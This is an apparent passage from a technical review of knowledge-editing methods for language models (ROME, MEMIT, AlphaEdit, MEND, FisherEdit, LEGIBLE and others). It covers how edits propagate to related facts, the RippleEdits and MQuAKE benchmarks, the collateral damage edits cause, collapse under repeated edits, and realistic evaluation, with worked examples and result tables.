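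Now suppose the developer protects Halden Shipping in the way AlphaEdit does. The projection removes the part of $k_*$ that lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$. The change has to use this direction and still turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, so it must be scaled up by dividing by 0.64:

$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{0.64}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

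| Key | Output before | After ROME | After the protected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Halden Shipping $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0, 1.4)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
| Dana Reyes $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0.75, 0.25)$ |

The output for Dana Reyes has changed, but the output for Halden Shipping has not. This calculation leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes. With the penalty, the edit would go only 39% of the way to its target in this example.

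ROME's matrix $C$ offers a weaker form of the same protection. If $C$ gave the direction of Halden Shipping's key ten times the weight of the perpendicular direction, ROME would return $(0.51, 0.89)$ for Halden Shipping and $(0.64, 0.36)$ for Dana Reyes. As that weight grows, ROME's answer approaches the protected edit. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ROME and AlphaEdit as opposite extremes of one objective, with unlimited weight on the new facts in ROME and on the old facts in AlphaEdit.

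An edit therefore spreads through overlap between keys, not through logical implication. The plain edit changed the output for Halden Shipping, which has nothing to do with who runs Norvik, but not the output for Dana Reyes, who no longer works at Norvik. The protected edit did change the output for Reyes, but only because protecting Halden Shipping left no other direction to use, and nothing in the arithmetic represents her departure.

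A real block has thousands of dimensions, so an edit has far more room to avoid other keys. Later layers also process the edited output, so a question that names Norvik may pick up some consequences of the change. Still, the same pattern shows up in GPT-J. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, grouped edits by how close their keys were to those of neighbouring facts, and compared five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were closer to the edited one. Facts that should have changed did so more often when their keys were moderately close, but very close keys could make this less likely when the facts needed different new answers. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so something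 else about closely related facts could explain part of them.

### Hypernetwork editors

An update can also come from a hypernetwork instead of a formula. A hypernetwork is a small network trained to produce changes to the weights of a larger one. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, the best known of these editors. MEND starts from the gradient, the change that one step of ordinary training on the new answer would make. For a single token, this is a column multiplied by a row, like ROME's update. MEND converts the column and row into ones that make a better edit, then multiplies them to get the update. This takes much less computation than processing the full matrix.

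MEND is trained so that the edited model gives the new answer to a reworded question and keeps its predictions on an unrelated input close to the original ones. A developer could in principle choose training examples that teach the hypernetwork other effects, as *PropMEND* (2025) does for propagation. But the hypernetwork learns to edit one set of weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND gets worse as successive edits move the model away from its starting point, and eventually stops working. MALMEN, a later editor of the same type, can change thousands of facts at once.

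### Where tracing points and where edits work

ROME and MEMIT are based on the assumption that a developer should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and then made a ROME edit at each one. If the assumption held, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had located the fact.

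Tracing results had almost no relationship to edit success. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts outside the usual editing range.

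Scores that high leave little variation for tracing to explain, but Hase and colleagues got similar results with scores for reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with other editing methods. They also tried other editing goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. In all these tests, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

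Meng and colleagues had reported the opposite in their original paper, where tracing effects and edit quality both peaked in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two findings are compatible because the earlier comparison used averages over many facts, while the later one tested whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped identify a good position for edits, the last token of the subject's name. But trying out edits is a better way to choose a layer.

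Later work has mostly moved in that direction. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in no fixed order, rather than writing from left to right as ordinary models do. Tracing pointed to the same region in both types. The best layers for editing overlapped with that region but did not match it exactly, so the researchers chose layers by measuring edit success. *LOKI* (2026) goes further and suggests that using a fixed layer for every fact limits editing methods.

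Hase and colleagues propose that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added. This explains why ROME works at so many layers, and it means that an edit can succeed without changing the stored original fact.

### The strongest editors of 2025 and 2026

AlphaEdit became the standard baseline, and much of the work since has examined why it succeeds and when it stops working. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit only partly protects the keys it is meant to leave undisturbed. The true null space usually contains only the zero vector, so AlphaEdit has to project onto an approximate one. The disturbance to the supposedly protected keys therefore grows with each edit, and it was often larger than MEMIT's.

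Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, switched off AlphaEdit's projection. In Llama 3 8B, efficacy, generalisation and specificity hardly changed over most settings. Only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's threshold, so the projection left almost every edit as it was. Performance depended mainly on the penalty on large changes, and it collapsed when the researchers made that penalty very weak. Lowering the threshold so that the projection removed more directions improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy, much as in the two-dimensional example, where protecting one key left little room for the edit.

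The choice of text used to estimate the protected keys also matters. *Moir* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit remained stable on OLMo 2 and Llama 3 whichever text it used. On Qwen3, however, using statistics from Wikipedia text reduced mathematics and coding scores to near zero, while the statistics that *Moir* proposes kept them close to their original level. *LOKI* reports that collecting the statistics for Llama 3 8B takes about 56 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor.

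The newer editors mainly change how they limit an edit's side effects. FisherEdit replaces the projection with a separate penalty for each weight. It uses 1,000 exam questions to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and penalises changes to sensitive weights more heavily. Yang and colleagues compared 13 editors on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, applying edits in sequence. FisherEdit had the best average on all three and AlphaEdit came second. On Llama 3 8B the gap was small, with FisherEdit scoring 90.9% on generalisation against AlphaEdit's 90.2%, and 75.7% on specificity against 73.3%. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5 7B, where FisherEdit scored 71.1% on generalisation and AlphaEdit scored 64.2%.

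*CrispEdit* (2026) returns to fine-tuning, training five feed-forward matrices on the new facts but confining the changes to directions that should hardly affect the model's general abilities. Unlike ROME and its successors, it does not need to locate a subject in the sentence, so it is easier to use on statements that don't fit the subject-relation-object form. It reports top editing scores with the model's other abilities nearly intact. Yang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison of 13 editors, so these results don't establish whether it is stronger than the editors they tested.

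Other editors deal with the way changes build up. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) controls the length of the value vector that each edit writes, so that growth in one edit does not feed into the next. Liu and colleagues addressed the gap between editing facts one at a time and editing them all at once. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 sequential edits, while a single joint edit still worked with 10,000 facts. Their update keeps a running summary of all earlier keys and, apart from rounding errors, gives the same weights after each new fact as a joint edit of all the facts so far. Huang and colleagues' editor chooses the new values for a fact and its neighbours together, and makes no edit if the planned values would not produce the right answers.

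These refinements offer little to a developer who has one fact to correct, since ROME already changes a single answer almost every time. They matter when developers correct the same model month after month. Even then, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested performed worse over long runs of edits. A later section covers this problem.

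### Why these methods suit replacement

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit find the value to write by searching for a vector that makes the model produce a chosen answer. When a retracted fact has a replacement, the replacement provides that answer. If Berg now runs Norvik, the developer can search for a vector that yields "Tomas Berg". The edit may still be shallow. It often propagates poorly to related facts, and the tests of belief depth discussed in the section on training documents are harder to pass than CounterFact.

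A withdrawal provides no such answer. The developer could lower the probability of "Dana Reyes", as Hase and colleagues did in one of their experiments, but the model still has to produce an answer, and the probability taken from Reyes may go to another name, which would replace one unsupported claim with another. The developer could instead write in "unknown" as the new object. But "Norvik's chief executive is unknown" is a claim about the world, which is different from the model lacking the information. The edit could also spread to companies with overlapping keys, so that the model starts to describe their chief executives as unknown too.

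Editing is even less suited to removal. If an edit works by overriding the old fact, that fact may remain in other layers, where a different question could bring it out. Edits are also directional, so changing what the model says about Norvik can leave intact what it says about Dana Reyes. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern in the weights that can identify the edited layer and the relation that was changed. Someone with access to the weights could use this pattern to learn that a developer had altered a fact about a chief executive, which would suggest where to start looking for the old name. A laboratory procedure is a further difficulty because it is not a single triple.

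## Checking whether an edit reaches related facts

The test list for Norvik includes questions about who reports to the board and whether the founder still runs the company, because a replacement should change those answers along with the chief executive's name. The small model that Hase and colleagues edited in their artificial world failed almost all such questions. Researchers usually use one of two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits or MQuAKE, to measure how well edits to ordinary language models carry over to related facts.

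### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata triples covering 54 relations. They describe it as a set of 5,000 edits, although the three groups they list add up to 4,000. The 2,000 recent edits are real facts that entered Wikidata or changed there in the 250 days after July 2022, so they resemble news from after an older model was trained. The 1,000 random edits are false and give each subject a wrong object of the right type, such as London as the capital of France. The 1,000 popular edits are false in the same way, but their subjects had Wikipedia pages among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. Models tend to store many facts about such subjects, so more facts depend on each edit.

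Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions covering six criteria. The researchers generated the questions by applying hand-written rules to Wikidata. The examples below follow from an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow from the edit by a rule | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
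| Compositionality I | Facts about the new object, reached through the subject | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The edited fact, reached through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
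| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity detect collateral damage, while the other four criteria measure propagation. An average over all six therefore mixes the two.

The researchers tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They tested MEMIT only on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEND only on GPT-2 XL. For comparison, they also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact before each question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Accuracy for LLaMA, in per cent, was as follows.

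| Criterion | Recent, ROME | Recent, prompt | Random, ROME | Random, prompt | Popular, ROME | Popular, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 16.7 | 59.6 | 54.3 | 71.1 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 74.8 | 35.5 | 73.8 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 85.0 | 49.5 | 80.3 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
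| Preservation | 97.6 | 99.5 | 17.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 69.6 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 60.8 | 82.8 | 48.7 | 82.5 | 49.4 | 81.3 |

ROME's edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject but often failed to reach facts that required an inference. Stating the new fact in the prompt did as well as ROME or better on every criterion. ROME also damaged much of what it should have left unchanged. After ROME edited facts about popular subjects, LLaMA correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions about those subjects' other relations, though it had answered them all correctly before.

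Cohen and colleagues then examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of these cases, something like "unknown" or "a mystery" in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%. So in most of the failures, the edit changed the model's answer about the related fact without correcting it. The "unknown" answers are errors when an edit is meant to replace a fact, but some of them would be right if it were meant only to withdraw the fact.

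ROME's scores rose with model size, from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX. Size mattered less for the prompt, with which LLaMA did about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from early editors and models released between 2019 and 2023.

### Chained and reversed questions

MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, tests edits with questions that require a chain of two to four facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world. The edited model should answer "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. The question never names the Eiffel Tower, which is the bridge, the entity that links the two facts.

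He and colleagues used ROME to edit layer 5 of GPT-J and asked for direct answers. When they changed the first fact in the chain, the model correctly answered 92.5% of questions about that fact and 90.8% about the second, but only 28.3% of the two-step questions. When they changed the second fact, it correctly answered 3.9% of the two-step questions.

Unedited models also get many such questions wrong. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two-step questions about facts they had learned in ordinary training. The models answered only 51% to 54% correctly when they did not write out any reasoning. An edited model that scores 50% may therefore be using its new fact about as well as it uses its old ones.

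Edits often fail on reversed questions as well, such as which company Tomas Berg runs. A 2022 analysis by Thibodeau, cited by He et al., found this one-way pattern in ROME's edits. The reversed question starts from the key for Berg instead of the key for Norvik, and the two may overlap very little. RippleEdits includes some reversed questions about symmetric relations, such as being a sibling, under logical generalisation, but it combines them with other kinds of inference and so does not measure reversal separately. There is much less direct evidence on reversal than on chained questions. A second edit can cover the reverse direction only when the reversed question has a single answer, unlike "Who is a citizen of Japan?"

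### Newer scores and how to read them

The standard RippleEdits procedure scores an edit only if the model gives the new answer when asked directly, and it uses only questions that the model could answer before the edit. This avoids counting a failed edit as poor propagation, but it also means that two editing methods may be tested on different questions.

Average scores on related facts can mislead when two editors succeed on different edits. Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in masked words, and then improved the adaptation to handle longer answers. The improvement raised the share of successful edits from 18% to 58%, while accuracy on logical generalisation apparently fell from 33% to 14%. On the nine facts that both versions edited successfully, however, both scored 33%. The lower average probably came from harder edits that only the improved version could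 make, though nine facts is a small sample. Anyone comparing editors should report how many edits succeeded and compare propagation on the edits that both editors completed.

The same caution applies to the results for ordinary models. MEMIT scored 19% on logical generalisation with Llama 3 8B and 6% with Qwen2.5 7B, but 44% of its edits succeeded in Llama and 99% in Qwen. On Compositionality I, it scored 45% with Llama and 39% with Qwen. The problem clearly persists in newer models, but these figures can't show which of the two handles it better.

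Huang and colleagues report much higher scores for newer editors. On popular edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalisation, and their own editor scored 72.1%. They gave every editor the related facts to write as well as the main one, so these scores measure how well an editor installs a group of connected facts, not how far a single edit spreads by itself. In a separate analysis of five editors on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did change, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same changed for the worse.

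A model can also score well by repeating the new object. *PropMEND* found that for 31.9% of the propagation questions in its RippleEdits test set, the answer appeared word for word in the edit. Further training all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the new facts raised accuracy on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the remaining propagation questions. MQuAKE has the same weakness. In Shi's tests of Qwen2.5 7B, the newly written object was the answer to 241 of the 300 two-step questions. Ordinary fine-tuning alone gave correct answers to 81% to 89% of such questions across the three models.

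Developers should therefore distinguish two kinds of chained question. The answer to "Who runs the company that Dana Reyes founded?" is the new object, Tomas Berg. "Where did Norvik's chief executive go to school?" uses Berg only as a bridge to a fact already stored in the model, so repeating his name doesn't answer it. With fine-tuning, Shi's three models answered about 30% of the bridge questions in MQuAKE correctly. On RippleEdits, the same method scored 26% to 30% on Compositionality I, which consists of bridge questions, and 76% to 80% on Compositionality II, where the answer is the new object.

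### The gradient-similarity account

One explanation for poor propagation is that logically related facts often depend on different parameters. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, noted that direct edits usually reach more than 90% accuracy while accuracy on related facts struggles to pass 50%. They proposed predicting which related facts will change by comparing gradients, the weight adjustments that would make each answer more likely. For a fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, with questions $q$ and answers $a$, they calculate

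$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A value near 1 means the same adjustment would make both answers more likely, and a value near 0 means an adjustment that makes one more likely would barely affect the other.

Qin and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, using mainly the popular edits from RippleEdits. An edit raised the probability of the correct new answer to a related question more when the related fact was more similar to the original fact, with a correlation of up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation for preservation and relation specificity, where the edit should leave the answer unchanged.

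They also examined three cases in which edits spread in odd ways, using an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian.

- **Negation.** The edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so an edit that strengthened one strengthened the other.
- **Over-spreading.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For this question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to that of the edit than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
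- **Other languages.** The researchers edited Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language and questioned it in the other. Gradient similarity was close to zero, and the edits carried over poorly.

The paper's conclusion attributes all three failures to low gradient similarity, but in its own negation results, an edit spread to the negated sentence because the similarity was high. Gradient similarity may therefore predict whether an edit will change an answer, but not whether the answer should change.

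The evidence for this account is correlational, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Their data fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of the correlation may only reflect whether the edit worked. Huang and colleagues similarly found, with more editors, that facts whose parameters had been more closely linked in pre-training tended to change together. But gradients may not be the best way to measure the connection. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared facts by the model's internal activity at one intermediate layer, which requires no gradients. Across 11,427 facts, the rank correlation between this measure and ripple effects was on average 62.2% higher than for the measures they compared it with. They mainly studied unintended changes, so their result may not hold as well for propagation.

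### The timing account

A second explanation is that the model may pass the edited layer before it can use the new fact. A transformer runs its layers in order and cannot return to an earlier one while producing a token. Suppose a developer writes "Norvik's chief executive is Tomas Berg" into layer 5, and a user asks who runs the company that Dana Reyes founded. The model must first identify the company as Norvik. If it does so only at layer 12, it has already passed the layer that holds the new fact, and it may retrieve the old one from a later layer.

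Experiments by He and colleagues offer some support for the timing account. When the edited fact was the second in the chain, moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 raised accuracy on two-step questions from 3.9% to 10.0%. This happened even though accuracy on reworded questions about the edited fact itself fell from 79.7% to 28.1%, so the later position does seem to have helped. When the edited fact came first, the same move lowered two-step accuracy from 28.3% to 3.3%. That also fits the timing account but is weaker evidence, because after the move the model answered only 31.7% of direct questions about the edited fact correctly.

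They then wrote the same fact into six layers between 5 and 20. Accuracy rose to 39.8% when the edited fact came second, but was only 23.3% when it came first, slightly below the result for layer 5 alone. Part of the rise may be spurious, because He and colleagues found that these models tend to give the edited answer whatever the question, and that answer is correct for a chain that ends in the edited fact. The six-layer edit also cut specificity on CounterFact from 76.3% to 17.0% and made the model's text much more repetitive.

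Shi tested the timing account more directly by changing an unedited model's internal vectors partway through a question. Shi replaced the vector at the end of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person, with the one the model forms when it processes the country's name in a neutral sentence. In the early and middle layers, this raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the country. The substitution did not help in late layers, so the model evidently needs the bridge (here, the country) before then.

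The same procedure improved fine-tuned models. Inserting the vector for the new bridge entity raised their accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the bridge questions from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The models could therefore still recall what they knew about the new entity, but fine-tuning had not produced a bridge they could use to look it up. For example, after Shi taught Qwen2.5 that gelato came from Portugal, the model still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

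These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. They also show that the choice of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because Shi's fine-tuning adjusted every layer and still failed. What an edit writes at the bridge matters too. The timing account covers only chained questions that a model answers without writing out intermediate steps. It does little to explain why an edit made in English fails in Chinese, for which gradient similarity is a more natural explanation.

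### Editing methods that aim at propagation

One way to update related facts is to identify them and edit them too. ChainEdit, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with logical rules. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, adding it to AlphaEdit raised logical generalisation from 60.5% to 62.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 60.4% to 60.9% on GPT-J. These gains are small, but they probably understate the advantage over editing one fact alone, because plain AlphaEdit was also given related facts. The approach cannot update a consequence that its rules leave out.

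*PropMEND* trains a hypernetwork like MEND's on questions about what follows from the new fact, instead of on rewordings of it. On RippleEdits questions whose answers did not appear in the edit, it scored 22.4% on the small Llama 3.2 model, while the next-best editor, MEMIT, scored 12.7%. Putting the new fact in the prompt, the simple method that did best in 2023, also scored 22.4%. On a second dataset, with invented people linked to well-known places and organisations, PropMEND's accuracy was 64.0% when the entities and relations had appeared in the hypernetwork's training, but 17.7% when both were new. This suggests that the editor had mostly learned inferences specific to its training data.

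Circuit-aware editing tries to train the steps a model uses in multi-step recall. CaKE, a 2025 editor by Yao and colleagues, has another language model write practice questions for each edit, then trains the edited model on them. It beat fine-tuning on the standard MQuAKE score for all three of Shi's models, for example by 75% to 71% on Qwen2.5 7B. Shi traced the whole gain to questions whose answers were already in CaKE's training text. On bridge questions, CaKE did no better than fine-tuning.

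Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, builds on the experiments on timing. It fine-tunes the model on the new fact with two added objectives. One pulls the internal vector for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a person towards the vector the model forms when it reads the new country's name. The other keeps the vector for the same phrase steady for a few other people. LEGIBLE needs no practice questions. The table gives, in per cent, accuracy on 213 bridge questions from MQuAKE and the share of facts about other subjects with the same relation that Qwen2.5 7B still answered correctly after the edit.

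| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Neighbouring facts kept, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's original facts, no edit | 54 | 51 | 52 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | 98 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 66 |

Models edited with LEGIBLE used their new facts in chains more reliably than facts from ordinary training. Under stricter scoring, which rejects any reply that also names the bridge or the old answer, their accuracy fell to between 45% and 53%, still above the 30% to 37% for original facts. The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model. However, Qwen2.5 lost a third of the neighbouring facts, and Shi edited one case at a time in these tests. In a separate test with 20 facts written together, Llama 3 8B answered 49% of two-step questions correctly with LEGIBLE, compared with 17% with fine-tuning.

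AlphaEdit did better in this comparison than its reputation for shallow edits suggests. The models used its edited facts nearly as well as their original ones, and it left almost all neighbouring facts unchanged. It did poorly when the question did not name the edited subject. When the edit changed only the second fact in a chain, AlphaEdit answered 6% to 12% of the questions correctly, while LEGIBLE answered 73% to 94%. In the Norvik example, AlphaEdit might therefore correctly answer where Norvik's chief executive went to school but fail on who runs the company that Reyes founded.

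### When the model reasons before answering

Almost all of these tests required an immediate answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which ought to help with chained questions. Once the model has written "the company that Reyes founded is Norvik", it processes the name from the first layer as part of the text, so the edit can take effect as it would for a direct question.

Whether step-by-step reasoning helps seems to depend on the editing method. *EngramEdit* (2026) compared eight methods on 3,000 MQuAKE cases, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. Its own method stores new facts in memory entries that particular sequences of words activate, so writing out an intermediate step can trigger the right entry. Step-by-step reasoning substantially improved this method's accuracy on chains of two, three and four facts, but it made three others,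 FT-L, AdaLoRA and MoEEdit, less accurate at every length. Methods that retrieve corrections while the model reasons, which a later section covers, also use the intermediate steps.

Few tests of weight edits have used models trained to reason at length, as opposed to models that are only prompted to reason. Shi included Qwen3 8B, which has a reasoning mode, but asked it only for direct answers. Extended reasoning could help an edit by giving the model more chances to use the new fact, but it could also undo the edit, because at any step the model may recall an old fact that the edit missed and work back to the old answer. *ThinkEval* (2025) tests for the second possibility by checking whether a model can still deduce an edited-out fact through a series of steps. For Norvik, a developer could ask the model to reason aloud about who founded the company and what founders there usually do, then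 check whether it arrives at Dana Reyes.

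## Checking what an edit damages

An edit that updates every dependent fact can still damage the model's other knowledge and abilities, mainly in three ways. Suppose a developer replaces Dana Reyes with Tomas Berg as chief executive of Norvik. The edited model may get nearby facts wrong, such as what Norvik makes. It may name Berg where he does not belong, for example as chief executive of Halden Shipping. It may also lose general ability, so that it does worse at arithmetic or stops writing coherent English.

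### Measuring each kind of damage

The most common check on nearby facts is CounterFact's specificity score, also known as the neighbourhood score. It counts a fact as preserved if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new object. For Halden Shipping, that means comparing the probabilities of "Ivar Lunde" and "Tomas Berg". The score detects when the new object becomes more probable than the correct answer, but it can miss other errors. If the edited model began to name a third person, the fact would still pass as long as Lunde remained more probable than Berg.

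Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured both kinds of error. They edited small models with ROME and then tested other facts about the same subject. In one 12-layer model, the correct answer stayed more probable than the new object for 82% of these facts, but it was still the model's first choice for only 25%. For most of the facts the model got wrong, its first choice was therefore neither the correct answer nor the new object. A developer should check which answer the model gives, and count separately how often it wrongly gives the new object.

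For general ability, researchers use standard exams and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity requires no questions or answers, so it is an easy first check for damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) used it to find single ROME edits that left GPT-J producing meaningless text.

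Perplexity checks can also miss serious damage to facts. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on one false fact at a time. Perplexity typically rose by only 2%, but specificity was just 10%.

### Repeated edits

The best-known results on repeated editing date from 2024 and concern editors from 2022. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one after another. At first, the models slowly forgot earlier edits, and new edits increasingly changed unrelated facts. Then the models suddenly lost nearly all the edited facts, failed at ordinary language tasks and stopped accepting new edits. With ROME, this sudden failure began after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending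 on the sample. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layer drifts so far from its original weights that the rest of the network can no longer use its output.

With ROME, a single edit caused the sudden collapse. When the researchers made the same edit on an untouched model, it damaged the model just as badly and moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. With MEMIT, the edits that broke the model after a long sequence did no such harm when they came first.

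Caddeo and colleagues still found such edits with ROME in 2026. The same four of their 1,000 edits made perplexity explode in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Two changed the twin cities of Chicago and Moscow, and two changed the locations of places called Arthur and Bay. The researchers suspect the cause is the way geographical facts are linked. Another possible cause is an unusual key, because all four prompts begin with a one-word subject, which the model reads with no text before it. R-ROME, a revised version of the method, corrects an inconsistency in how the original code handles keys.

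Later editors delay the collapse. RECT keeps only the largest entries in each update, PRUNE limits the disturbance that builds up in the weights, and AlphaEdit projects updates away from protected keys. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that all three still deteriorate over long runs of edits. In *BetaEdit*'s tests on Qwen3 4B, several editors fell from between 44% and 88% efficacy after 300 edits to zero after 5,000. AlphaEdit's null space is also only an estimate from a finite sample of keys, according to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026).

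The term in AlphaEdit's formula that protects earlier edits also protects general ability. *BetaEdit* proves that this term makes the combined change to the weights smaller, as long as successive edits do not pull the weights in opposing directions. In its experiments, shrinking every edit also reduced the combined change, but made the edits less successful. *BetaEdit* extends the projection to cover earlier edits, recomputing it every 1,000 edits or so, and adds a penalty for the remaining leakage. It reports that the resulting editor still works after 10,000 edits.

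To find which part of the weights editing damages, Zhang and colleagues split feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 8B into independent directions and measured the strength of each. The strongest directions, which accounted for only 5% of the total strength, alone recovered about 63% of the model's original performance on language tasks. Random changes to strong directions did far more harm than equally large changes to weak ones. MEMIT edits gradually rotated the strong directions, and the model held up for about 1,000 edits before collapsing almost completely by 2,000.

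Their remedy, REVIVE, deletes any part of an update that involves the strong directions. With this filter, MEMIT reached 83.5% efficacy on the question-answering dataset zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. This result is better evidence for their explanation than the rotation alone, because the filter intervenes on the supposed cause. But the filter also makes each update smaller, which could account for some of the benefit.

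### How realistic tests change the results

Earlier tests of editing overstated how well it worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced much of the problem to teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct tokens so far and checks only the next one. If the answer is "Tomas Berg", the model gets credit for predicting "Berg" after the test has supplied "Tomas", even if it would have begun with a different first name on its own. Earlier tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, used the same bare question for editing and testing, and gave partial credit.

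The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, and used editors to teach models the true answers to questions they had answered wrongly. In the realistic test, the model received an instruction with the question and wrote until it stopped naturally, and another language model judged the answer. On Llama 2 7B, six editors had an average success rate of 38.5%, although earlier tests had suggested about 96%. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits outside the original weights.

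| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

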